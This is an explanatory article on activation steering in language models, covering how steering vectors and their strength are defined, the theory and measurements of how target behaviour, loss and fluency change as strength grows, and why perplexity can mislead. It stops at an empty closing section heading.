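# Measuring what activation steering strength costs in fluency and capability

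## What is a steering coefficient, and what do its units mean?

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its weights, by adding a vector to the numbers the model computes internally. Researchers have used it to make models more or less sycophantic, to make them refuse more or less often, and to push them towards a topic such as weddings. The steering coefficient (or strength, written α) scales the vector. A small α may have no visible effect. A larger one usually produces more of the wanted behaviour but, past some point, also causes repetitive text, ignored instructions and wrong answers. Most measurements of this tradeoff come from open models of roughly 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with a few at 70 billion.

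### The update

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

A language model has a few dozen layers between its input and output. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that starts as a numerical code for the token. Each layer computes something from this vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the result back to the token's vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into next-token probabilities. The residual stream has 1,600 entries per token in GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, and several thousand in the open models used in current steering work.

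Steering interferes with this running sum. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, write the update as

h ← h + αv

where h is the residual stream at some layer and v is the steering vector. The remaining layers then run as usual on the altered h. Setting α to zero leaves the model alone, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. That is the entire operation, so the practical questions are where v comes from, which layer and which tokens receive it, and how big α should be.

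### Where the vector comes from

The simplest way to make a steering vector needs only one pair of prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced a method they called activation addition. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the residual stream at a chosen layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They multiplied the difference by a coefficient, usually below 15 in absolute value, and added the result to the residual stream at the start of a new prompt. With the love vector added, the model continued a prompt beginning "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. The method's weakness is that the vector also captures any other difference between the two prompts.

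*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition, which computes a steering vector from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter that matches the target behaviour and the other ends with the letter that matches its opposite. The steering vector is the mean difference between the two activations at the answer letter across all pairs. Because the question is identical within a pair, subtraction cancels most of what is unrelated to the behaviour, and averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces the remaining noise.

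Representation engineering, a family of methods that Zou and colleagues proposed in 2023, can start from the same kind of paired differences but takes their first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most. The component's sign is arbitrary, and its length is one by construction, so it provides no natural step size.

The fourth source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite h as a sum of a few directions out of a very large dictionary:

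h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a dictionary direction (an SAE feature), and each f is that feature's activation, which is zero for most features on most tokens. To steer, one finds a feature that seems to represent the target concept and uses its d as v, so there is no need to write contrasting prompts.

### Adding a feature or clamping it

Papers describe two different interventions on SAE features as steering with a strength. Adding replaces h with h + αd, which raises the feature's activation from f to roughly f + α. Clamping sets the activation to a fixed value c regardless of f, by replacing h with h + (c − f)d. Taimeskhanov and colleagues trace clamping to Bricken and colleagues in 2023 and to Templeton and colleagues' 2024 demonstration on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

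If a feature's activations on three tokens are 0, 3 and 9, adding 5 gives 5, 8 and 14. Clamping the feature to 5 sets all three activations to 5, which raises the first two by 5 and 2 but lowers the third by 4. "Strength 5" can therefore mean either the amount added to the activation or its final value, depending on the paper.

The distinction also matters for ordinary difference vectors. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises contrastive activation addition because its update has no term for how much of the behaviour is already present in a given context, so the same vector and α can produce different behaviour on different prompts.

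### Effect, cost and the kinds of damage

The effect of steering is the change in the target behaviour relative to the unsteered model. Degradation is any unwanted loss of fluency, relevance or capability relative to the same model. Sweeping α over a range and plotting effect against degradation gives a trade-off curve. The operating point is the single strength at which somebody reports or uses a method, and a headline result typically comes from one operating point.

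"Cost" covers three largely unrelated kinds of failure. The language can break down into loops, fragments or bad grammar. The model can also write well but fail to follow the instruction. For example, a model steered strongly with a wedding vector might answer a request for a pasta recipe with three polished paragraphs about bridesmaids. Finally, the answer can be fluent and on topic but wrong, because steering has disrupted the model's knowledge or reasoning.

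A measure of one of these may miss the others, sometimes by design. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerScope, an evaluation suite that scores them separately. A language-model judge is told to rate fluency from 0 to 2 while ignoring relevance, and relevance to the instruction from 0 to 2 while ignoring grammar. Standard tests such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and MATH (mathematics problems) cover knowledge and reasoning. The bridesmaid answer would score 2 for fluency and 0 for relevance, and MMLU and MATH would not detect it. The suite also tracks shifts in refusals and social bias, though it is less clear which of these shifts should count as losses.

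### Four conventions for α

Steering adds αv to the residual stream, and the length of this added vector is α times the length of v. Readers therefore need the length of v as well as α to know how large the addition is.

Turner et al. and Panickssery et al. multiply the raw difference by α. This makes α easy to interpret in contrastive activation addition, where α = 1 moves the residual stream by exactly the average gap between positive and negative examples. But that gap differs between behaviours, layers and models. Other researchers first divide v by its length, so that α is a distance in activation space.

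A more careful variant scales the added vector to the length of the residual stream. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, add a‖h‖w, where w has length one and ‖h‖ is the length (the norm) of the residual stream at that token. An a of 0.1 adds a vector one tenth as long as the residual stream vector. This makes sense because the layers of current models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before using it, so the length of the added vector matters mainly relative to that of the residual stream. With SAE features, α often multiplies the largest activation that the feature reached on a large collection of text.

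In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the residual norm is about 10 at the layer Sadeghi and Becker steer. A push of length 1 at that layer has a coefficient of 0.1 if the coefficient is a fraction of the norm, and 1 if it multiplies a unit vector. If it multiplies a raw difference of means, the coefficient depends on the length of that difference. With a made-up length of 2.5, it would be 0.4. Three papers could therefore report coefficients of 0.1, 1 and 0.4 for the same change to the model.

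The conversion also varies by model. Sadeghi and Becker needed a = 0.1 in LLaMA and Qwen3.5-9B, but only 0.01 in Gemma-3-12B, for pushes that disturbed predictions on unrelated text about equally. The residual norms at the steered layers are about 10 in LLaMA, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. The table gives the coefficient for each push under each convention. The last row assumes that the raw difference always has a quarter of the residual stream's norm.

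| What α multiplies | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual norm times a unit vector | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Unit vector | 1 | 4 | 400 |
| Raw difference (length assumed) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

Someone who used a unit-vector strength of 1 from LLaMA on Gemma would be steering at 1/400 of the comparable strength, and might well conclude that Gemma is hard to steer. Dividing by the norm removes most of the discrepancy but leaves a factor of ten.

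The remaining difference may come from how much the residual stream varies from text to text in each model. Sadeghi and Becker report an average variance per dimension, among texts of the same class, of about 0.01 in LLaMA and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. Both models have around 4,000 dimensions, so the typical spread is about 6 in LLaMA, against a norm of 10, and about 4,000 to 5,300 in Gemma, against a norm of 40,000. These numbers suggest that most of Gemma's vector is a large component shared by every text. A push of one tenth of the norm is therefore small compared with LLaMA's ordinary variation but nearly as large as Gemma's. Relative to that spread, the pushes of 1 and 400 are within about a factor of two of each other. This is a rough calculation on only two models, but it suggests that the norm is an imperfect measure of how large a change a push makes.

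Coefficients are no easier to compare across methods on the same model. For each method with an adjustable strength, Yang and colleagues chose the factor that gave the best average on a score combining the target concept, relevance and fluency. On Gemma-2-2B, the chosen factors ranged from 0.8 for a difference of means to 14 for RePS, a method that learns its vector by preference optimisation. This does not mean that RePS steers the model seventeen times as strongly. The search ranges also differed, from 0.2 to 5 for the difference of means and from 2 to 50 for RePS. For Spherical Steering, the range was 0.04 to 1, and its factor is not the length of an added vector because the method rotates h without changing its length.

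### Layer and token position

The same α can have different effects at different layers, even when two papers use the same convention and vector recipe. Panickssery and colleagues tried multipliers of 1 and −1 at every layer of Llama 2 Chat. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one. When Turner and colleagues applied their wedding vector at different layers of GPT-2-XL, the effect was present at the first layer, grew until layer 6 and then declined. At the best layer, more than 90% of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without steering. A coefficient may therefore be smaller in one paper simply because it was applied at a layer where the direction has more effect.

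Token position varies just as much, and with less discussion:

- Turner and colleagues add the vector at a few positions at the front of the prompt.
- Panickssery and colleagues add it at every position after the user's prompt and at none before.
- *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), one of the few studies to reach 70 billion parameters, applies it at every position, prompt included.
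- Sadeghi and Becker start from the last token of the prompt.

Steering only a few prompt tokens adds the vector a few times, while steering every token of a 200-token answer adds it at least 200 times. Steering the prompt affects the answer indirectly even if no answer token is steered, because the model computes later tokens' activations using those of earlier tokens.

### How pushes at several layers add up

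Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so a steering vector added at layer 13 is still present at layer 14. Steering both layers therefore adds the second vector to the first. If the vectors at neighbouring layers point in similar directions, as one would expect for the same behaviour, the size of the total shift grows almost in proportion to the number of steered layers, while the reported α does not change.

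Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, ran a control for this. They steered two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, toward six personality traits, choosing one to five layers at a time. In one condition, every chosen layer received α = 1. In the other, each of the K chosen layers received α = 1/√K, which keeps the total magnitude roughly fixed as layers are added. To check fluency, they had the steered model explain its answer and measured the explanation's perplexity, meaning how poorly a separate model, GPT-2-medium, predicted the text.

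The contrast between α = 1 and α = 1/√K, where K is the number of steered layers, is sharpest for the trait "desire to create allies" on Llama, using one set of layers for all inputs, chosen for its average effect on the correct answers. At α = 1, average perplexity rose over the unsteered model by 2 with one layer, 5 with two, 160 with three and 810 with four. At 1/√K, the rises were 2, 3, 7 and 7. Steering all 32 layers of Llama at α = 1 lowered the probability of the trait-matching answer on every trait, by 12 to 32 percentage points, and the text collapsed on three of the six traits. Steering the same 32 layers at α = 1/√32, or about 0.18, raised that probability by 8 to 12 points and kept perplexity within 15 of the baseline. The damage at α = 1 therefore came from the sum of the pushes rather than the number of layers steered.

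Of the 942 severe collapses, in which perplexity rose by more than 100, 915 came from that one trait on Llama at α = 1. Aya barely reacted to either schedule, even with all 32 layers steered, so a total push that severely degrades one 8-billion-parameter model can have almost no effect on another.

The 1/√K rule holds the total push exactly constant only when the vectors are equally long and perpendicular. In Llama's middle layers, Nelwan and Wicaksono found an average cosine of 0.65 between the vectors of different layers (1 would mean identical directions, 0 perpendicular ones). The sum of K equally long vectors with pairwise cosine c is √(K + K(K − 1)c) times as long as one vector. With K = 5 and c = 0.65, that is about 4.2 times, so at α = 1, without that scaling, the total more than quadruples between one layer and five. Scaling each push by 1/√5 reduces the factor to about 1.9. The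 total therefore still nearly doubles in the control, ignoring how the layers in between respond, and text quality mostly held up.

### Early cost reports, 2023 and 2024

Steering papers have reported losses in fluency or capability from the start, but the early figures come from old models and mostly cover one strength at a time, so they are mainly of historical interest.

Turner and colleagues found that GPT-2-XL, steered with their wedding vector at a coefficient of 1, predicted sentences unrelated to weddings about as well as before. In their toxicity experiment, however, steering made the output worse in other ways. On OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, it cut a toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, but disfluency (perplexity under a separate scoring model) rose from 8.9 to 13.8 and the similarity between prompt and continuation fell from 0.369 to 0.329. Toxicity and disfluency both changed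 less on LLaMA-3-8B, which a later revision of the paper added, with toxicity falling from 0.114 to 0.108 and disfluency rising from 6.3 to 6.7.

Panickssery and colleagues reported at the end of 2023 that larger multipliers degraded open-ended answers, according to both GPT-4 and human readers, so they restricted the range of multipliers they used. In the same paper, steering had no significant effect on MMLU. They sampled ten questions from each of its 57 subjects, rewrote them as a choice between A and B, and recorded the probability of the correct letter. The two findings are compatible because the model doesn't have to write a sentence in this kind of test.

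The reports from 2024 were less reassuring. Von Rütte and colleagues found that steering made models worse at predicting high-quality conversations written by people. Stickland and colleagues found that, in some cases, steering hurt performance about as much as halving the pre-training compute, a result that Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite as an early warning about large α.

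## What happens to a model's output as the coefficient grows?

As α grows, the target behaviour usually becomes more common and then levels off, while the model's predictions of ordinary text get worse, slowly at first and then quickly. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) observed both patterns in 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models. They assumed, without a derivation, that the probability of a concept appearing follows a tanh curve, which is S-shaped and flat at both ends, and that the logarithm of perplexity grows as α². A later derivation by Taimeskhanov and colleagues supports the α² law only when α is small.

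### A model simple enough to solve

The derivation starts from an artificial language whose vocabulary splits into equal-sized concepts that share no tokens, such as lower-case letters and capitals. Every context belongs to one concept. A token z follows a context of its own concept with probability a, and any other context with a lower probability b. Both a and b may differ from token to token.

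The model is equally simple. It stores one vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every token. A softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total to get probabilities. The model has no attention, no normalisation and no layer after the steered one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume perfect training, meaning that the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. Gradient descent can get very close to this in the artificial language, where they reached a loss of 1.3318 and the lowest possible value was about 1.3317.

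The steering vector is a difference of means, the average h over contexts that express the target concept minus the average over contexts that do not. Scores are linear in h, so adding αv raises each token's score by α times a fixed number. Apart from a constant that the softmax cancels, this number is the token's log-odds:

M(z) = (mean of log p(z | c) over positive contexts) − (mean of log p(z | c) over negative contexts)

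A token with M = 1 is typically about 2.7 times as probable after a positive context as after a negative one. In the artificial language, every token of the target concept has a positive M, and every other token has an M of zero or less. The probability of z under steering is

p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Steering therefore reweights the probabilities that the model already had. A token with a high M but a tiny starting probability needs a large α before it appears at all.

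### Single tokens rise and then fall

Differentiating the formula gives the rate at which a token's probability changes:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z)·(M(z) − m(α))

The mean of M over the steered model's predictions, m(α), always rises with α because steering keeps moving probability towards tokens with high M. A token gains probability while its M is above this mean and loses probability once the mean has passed it. Most tokens' probabilities therefore rise to a single peak and then fall. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, whose probabilities rise throughout, and those with the lowest M, whose probabilities fall throughout.

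Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to "table", "pleasant" and "joyful", and a joy vector adds 0, 1 and 2 to their logits.

| α | "table" (M = 0) | "pleasant" (M = 1) | "joyful" (M = 2) | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 | 0.996 |

Although "pleasant" belongs to the target concept, its probability peaks at 0.40 near α = 1.3, where m(α) equals the word's own log-odds of 1, and then declines. Moderate steering spreads probability over several joy words, but strong steering concentrates it on the most extreme one. This is one way steering can make text repetitive, since the model loses the target concept's ordinary words as well as words unrelated to it.

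The probability of an off-target token always peaks at a lower α than that of a target token. Some off-target tokens peak at a negative α, so their probability only falls as α increases from zero.

### The target concept follows an S-shape

Let F be the total probability of the target concept's tokens, which is the last column of the table. Summing the previous equation over those tokens gives

dF/dα = F(1 − F)·(mean of M inside the concept − mean of M outside it)

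If the gap between the two means were constant, this would be the equation of the logistic curve, the standard S-shape in which F changes slowly near 0 and 1 and fastest in between. The gap varies with α, so F follows an S-curve with its horizontal axis unevenly stretched. In the artificial language, the gap is always positive for the target concept, so F never falls as α rises.

A sweep over positive strengths may show only part of an S-shaped curve. The joy words start at 0.30, so the sweep misses the flat lower end and shows a rise that steepens a little until about α = 0.9, then slows down. The curve for a concept that starts near zero is flat at first, so a researcher who tries only small coefficients could wrongly conclude that the vector does nothing.

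If a concept contains none of the tokens with the highest or lowest M, its probability tends to zero as α grows in either direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write that it returns to its unsteered value, but under their formula the change tends to minus the starting probability, so the probability itself tends to zero. The reweighting also implies this, because all the probability ends up on the highest-M tokens. This affects capability, since steering a model hard towards joy eventually removes the words it needs to answer a question about tables.

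### Loss rises as α squared near zero

Loss on fixed text is the steered model's average surprise, per token, at text that it did not write. It is also called cross-entropy, and its unit here is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Near α = 0, the increase in loss is

½ · (average variance of M) · α²

The variance of M is taken over the unsteered model's predictions in one context, then averaged over contexts. If all the plausible next tokens have the same M, steering raises their scores equally, which the softmax cancels out, but if they differ widely in M, steering reorders them and makes the predictions worse.

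With perfect training, the loss has no linear term in α, because its slope is the steered model's mean of M minus the data's mean of M, and the two are equal at α = 0. In the joy example the variance of M is 0.33, so the loss rises by about 0.16α² for small α.

The effect, by contrast, initially grows in proportion to α. At α = 0.1, the joy words have gained 0.025 in probability and the loss has risen by 0.0017 nats, which is also the KL divergence between the unsteered and steered predictions. At α = 1, the joy words have gained 0.30 and the loss has risen by 0.21 nats. A tenfold increase in α therefore multiplies the effect by 12 and the rise in loss by more than 100. This is the best theoretical reason to expect that weak steering can do little damage, though it doesn't guarantee that weak steering has enough effect to be useful.

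If damage grows with the square of the coefficient, it rises slowly at first, which can look like a threshold. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), fluency largely survived at strengths of about 0.4 to 0.6, and perplexity worsened significantly only from 0.8. These results are compatible with a squared law, under which the damage at 0.8 would be four times that at 0.4, but they are also compatible with a real threshold.

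### Very large coefficients make the prompt irrelevant

The simple model breaks down when α is large because it lacks normalisation. Its predicted loss keeps rising, eventually linearly. In the joy example, the slope approaches 1.65 nats per unit of α, which is the difference between the highest M and the mean M in the data.

In a transformer, every later layer rescales the residual stream before using it, so what the layer adds stays below a fixed size, however large α becomes. The residual stream at the end of the network is

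h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) collects everything that the later layers add. R(α) stays bounded while αv grows without limit. The model normalises this sum once more before it scores the tokens, so its length drops out and its direction approaches that of v. The scores then depend on v alone. The prompt has no influence, and neither does anything the model has written so far.

How soon this happens depends on the length of αv relative to that of h. Suppose h has length 10, about the figure for LLaMA-3.1-8B in the previous section, and v is a unit vector at right angles to it. Ignoring R, the cosine between h + αv and v is then 0.10 at α = 1, 0.71 at α = 10 and 0.995 at α = 100.

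Once the model makes the same prediction everywhere, a larger α cannot make that prediction worse, so the loss levels off, though it may do so at a very high value. Taimeskhanov and colleagues plot GPT-2's added loss on a scale that runs to 30 nats. Uniform guessing among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a total loss of 10.8 nats. A strongly steered model can do worse than guessing because it gives nearly all its probability to a few words that rarely come next in real text.

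The most probable next tokens usually fit the concept. At α = 200 they included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" for joy, and "murderous", "terror" and "deadly" for evil. The tokens for lying were odder and included "absurd", "thieves" and "truth".

The limit applies when the vector is added at every position. If a method steers only a few prompt tokens, it does not add αv directly to the residual streams of the answer tokens, so the argument does not apply.

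A fixed next-token distribution produces a loop if one token dominates it and a jumble if many tokens share the probability. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports both failures at finite steering strengths. Some models collapsed into repetitions such as "contentment contentment", while others became incoherent, and Qwen2.5 switched into Chinese. The shape of the limiting distribution plausibly determines which failure a model shows, but this has not yet been tested directly.

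### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven models with up to 8 billion parameters: a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters, three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, three of Qwen 3, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They steered the models towards twelve concepts, including joy, evil, sycophancy, mathematics and coding.

Gemma 3 12B wrote the positive examples, 500 texts that expressed the concept. The negative examples were either 500 texts expressing its opposite or 500 that the model under test wrote from an empty prompt. The residual stream was averaged over each text, and the steering vector was the difference between the positive and negative means. This vector was added at every position of the prompt. The main plots use a middle layer.

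Next-token probabilities largely followed the predictions. Most of the plotted tokens became more probable and then less so, while a few kept rising. Steering only the last token, giving the vector unit length, or building it from ten examples of each kind instead of 500 produced the same shapes. However, the plotted tokens were among the eight most probable at α = 200, so the test is better evidence about the tokens the vector promotes than about the vocabulary as a whole. The simple model was also less good at predicting which tokens would end up most probable. These tokens had the most extreme log-odds when the last layer was steered, but generally not when a layer in the middle of the network was steered.

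For the S-curve, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, or 384 texts per point. Gemma 3 12B judged whether each text expressed the concept. Most of the curves were S-shaped, but there were several kinds of exception:

- At some strengths, a punctuation mark such as a dash or full stop became the most probable token, and concept words gave way to degenerate text.
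- Early layers gave erratic curves, and Llama 2 was less consistent than the other models.
- Hard concepts such as lying gave less clean curves than easy ones such as joy.
- In Gemma 3 1B, steered towards evil, the concept seemed to appear, dip and then return.

The dip was mostly a judging error. At low strengths the model produced words such as "cold" and "sad", and the judge counted them as evil. When the researchers added examples of related words that should not count, most of the early spike disappeared. The correction is reasonable, but they made it after seeing a curve that did not fit the theory, so the corrected curve is weaker support than one that fitted the first time. Switching to another instruction-tuned judge made little difference, but a small base model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, was an unreliable judge.

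The experiments best supported the predictions about loss. On a million tokens from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, every model's loss formed a U-shaped curve around α = 0 and plateaued at large positive and negative strengths. Because of the plateau, the α² law of von Rütte and colleagues cannot hold over a whole sweep, and a parabola fitted near the bottom of the U will overestimate the damage at large strengths. In the test that used the evil vector, MMLU accuracy also fell as α grew.

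### Does steering always hurt?

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude from the U-shape that "steering always hurts global performance". The mathematics supports this only for a perfectly trained model. If the model's probabilities differ from the data's, the loss has a first-order term:

change in loss ≈ (model's mean of M − data's mean of M)·α + ½ · variance · α²

For small enough α, the first term is larger in magnitude than the second. When the data contain more of what the vector promotes than the model predicts, the first term is negative for positive α, so a weak push along the vector lowers the loss and a weak push the other way raises it. The argument also holds outside the artificial language. In a real transformer, M(z) becomes the rate at which token z's score changes with α in a given context, and the slope is still the mean of M(z) under the model minus its mean in the data.

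Suppose that in real text "table", "pleasant" and "joyful" come next with frequencies of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, while the model still predicts 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The mean of M is 0.50 in the data and 0.35 under the model, so the loss initially falls by 0.15 nats per unit of α. It reaches its minimum near α = 0.39, about 0.031 nats below the unsteered loss. By α = 0.76 the loss is back to its unsteered value, and any larger α makes it higher than that. The second derivative of the loss is a variance, so in this simple model the curve bends upwards everywhere and has only one minimum.

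Before activation steering, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied the same exponential reweighting in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, with any function f of the text in place of M. They proved that the loss is lowest at the α where the model's mean of f equals the data's. The loss falls by at least the squared gap between the original means, divided by twice the product of the text's length in tokens and an upper bound on the variance of f. In the example, the gap is 0.15 and the variance never exceeds 0.60, which guarantees a gain of 0.019 nats, and the actual gain is larger. The researchers were concerned that language models drift as they generate text. GPT-2's text was much less predictable than real text, equivalent to choosing among about 61 words at each step rather than 24, and a reweighting of this kind could correct the mismatch.

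Any gain from a steering vector in this way is probably small, because good training makes the gap between the means small for most directions, and the range of helpful strengths shrinks with it. But the gap is unlikely to be exactly zero for any real model and text. Several of the eleven models had instruction tuning, which moves a model's predictions away from raw web text like FineWeb. A vector that happened to push such a model back towards the style of web pages could lower its loss on FineWeb.

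The published curves cannot rule this out, because they cover strengths from −100 to 100 on vertical scales of 15 to 40 nats, where a dip of a few hundredths of a nat would be invisible. They are good evidence that strong steering hurts in both directions, but they provide little evidence about very weak steering.

Benchmarks offer some indirect evidence of improvement. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations instead of adding a vector, found that steered models in many cases scored higher than the unsteered model on a set of short benchmarks. Those scores were highly sensitive to answer format, so steering that made a model state its answers more plainly could raise them without improving its knowledge or reasoning. The loss argument doesn't predict whether benchmark scores will rise.

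### When the answer also has to make sense

The S-curve measures whether a concept is present in the output. The judge was instructed to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a string of joy words counts as a complete success. The curve can therefore stay near 1 while the text becomes incoherent.

Requiring a coherent answer changes the shape of the curve. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered responses from three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, using 150 concepts and 50 prompts. GPT-5-nano sorted the responses into three groups: those where the concept was missing, those where it was present in a coherent answer to the prompt, and those where the model failed to answer coherently. Human annotators agreed well with these labels (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was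 0.83).

As α rose, responses without the concept became steadily rarer and incoherent ones steadily more common. Successful responses first increased and then decreased. Averaged over all the strengths tried, between 11% and 23% of responses succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. These averages include strengths that were too low or too high to work well, so they understate what a well-chosen strength can achieve.

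The inverted U and the S-curve are compatible because success requires both the concept and coherence, and beyond some strength coherence falls faster than the concept's presence can grow. A researcher who measures only presence will see a plateau and may conclude that the strongest setting is safe. Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore propose choosing α by first limiting quality loss, then maximising presence within that limit.

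Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, compared the probabilities of prepared answers instead of using judges. For each question they wrote one answer that expressed the concept and one that expressed its opposite, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. "Preference" is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. "Utility" is the log-odds that the model produces either answer. They treat utility as a sign that the model is still doing the task. They tested Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

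Preference rose linearly at small coefficients, then curved and flattened. Utility was highest near zero, declined as the coefficient grew in either direction, and eventually stabilised. The flattening of preference is more informative than the flat top of a probability's S-curve, because a probability cannot exceed 1, while preference is a log-ratio and has no upper limit. Under the simple reweighting formula, the log-ratio of two competing tokens would keep rising linearly, with a slope equal to the difference between their log-odds. Its flattening in real models suggests that the formula no longer applies.

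Xu and colleagues attribute both the bend and the fall in utility to activations leaving the region the model encountered in training, where later layers can process them reliably. The curves they fitted based on this idea matched the data closely. Normalisation would also flatten both curves, since every score approaches a fixed limit. Both explanations can be true, and a close fit does not show how much each contributes. The difference matters in the middle of the range, well before the prompt becomes irrelevant, because keeping activations near their usual region might reduce the damage there, while the normalisation explanation suggests no such remedy.

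None of these shapes determines the useful strength for a particular case. In the data of Fan and colleagues, the output for some concepts went from not showing the concept to being incoherent within a narrow range of α, while for others it changed gradually and a wide range of α gave successful answers. The position and width of the successful range varied mainly with the concept and less with the prompt.

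## What does perplexity reveal about a steered model, and when does it mislead?

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

The expression inside the exponential is the average loss per token in nats, so perplexity is that loss on a different scale. A perplexity of 10 means the model did as well, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step. An extra 0.21 nats of loss multiplies perplexity by about 1.23, and an extra 0.69 nats doubles it.

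Steering papers use "perplexity" for two different measurements. One is the loss on fixed text, described in the previous section, converted to a perplexity. The other is output perplexity, which a separate model computes on text the steered model has written. Papers often label both "PPL" and describe both as a fluency check.

### What each measurement can detect

Loss on fixed text tests the steered model's predictions across ordinary language, including words that the model would no longer write. The text stays the same as α changes, so differences in length, punctuation or vocabulary cannot affect the comparison. However, the model is given the correct token after each prediction, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes and cannot fall into a repetitive loop. The loss can therefore understate the damage in a long answer. The loss can also rise when steering works as intended.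 A model steered towards weddings will probably assign less probability to an article about plumbing, even if everything it writes is grammatical.

Output perplexity applies to the text a user would read. It usually rises sharply when the words are scrambled or the grammar breaks down. But it can mislead, because it can be high for good text and low for bad text.

Using a steered model to score its own output is circular, because the same steering that makes it write "contentment contentment" also makes it assign that phrase a high probability. The resulting score only shows how concentrated the model's predictions are. An unsteered copy of the model avoids this problem, and *Angular Steering* uses one as its scorer.

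The joy example from the previous section, with the words "table", "pleasant" and "joyful", shows how far apart these numbers can be. The figures in the table rest on the assumption that each word is as common in real text as the unsteered model predicts.

| α | Fixed text, scored by the steered model | Steered output, scored by the unsteered copy | Steered output, scored by the steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
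| −1 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 85 | 17 | 1.4 |

At a steering strength of α = 4, the model writes "joyful" 91% of the time. Its perplexity on real text is very high, yet it assigns lower perplexity to its own output than to the unsteered model's.

In the row for α = −1, steering away from joy makes the model write "table" more often, which was already the most likely word. Output perplexity measured by the unsteered copy therefore falls, even though the steered model has become worse at predicting real text. For small α, output perplexity in this example changes roughly in proportion to α. It falls if steering promotes words that were already likely and rises if it promotes unlikely ones.

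*Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) reports a similar dip in real output, although its method changes next-token scores directly instead of activations. With a style prior built from *Don Quixote*, perplexity under the unsteered model fell from 43.4 to 21.1 at a strength of 0.1, then exceeded 1,500 at 0.8. The rise is a clear sign of collapse, but the earlier fall is poor evidence that the prose became more fluent.

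### Repetition lowers output perplexity

Language models are good at predicting a phrase they have just seen. Suppose a scoring model gives each token of a seven-token phrase a probability of 0.1 the first time. The phrase then repeats four times, and each repeated token gets 0.95. The average loss over the 35 tokens is

(7 × 2.303 + 28 × 0.051) / 35 ≈ 0.50 nats

which is a perplexity of about 1.65. A fluent sentence whose tokens each get 0.15 has a perplexity of about 6.7, so the loop looks four times better. The phrase on its own would have scored 10. More repeats would bring the score down towards 1.05.

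*Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) tested how repetition affects perplexity, using GPT-2-large to score 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles. Repeating the last ten tokens of each passage twelve times lowered mean perplexity from 412 to 4.8. Even three repeats lowered the perplexity of every passage.

Looping is one of the typical failures of steered models. Output perplexity can rise as the text begins to break down, then fall once the model settles into a loop. Someone who checks only one high steering strength could see a normal perplexity and conclude that the text is fine.

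### Perplexity against judged fluency

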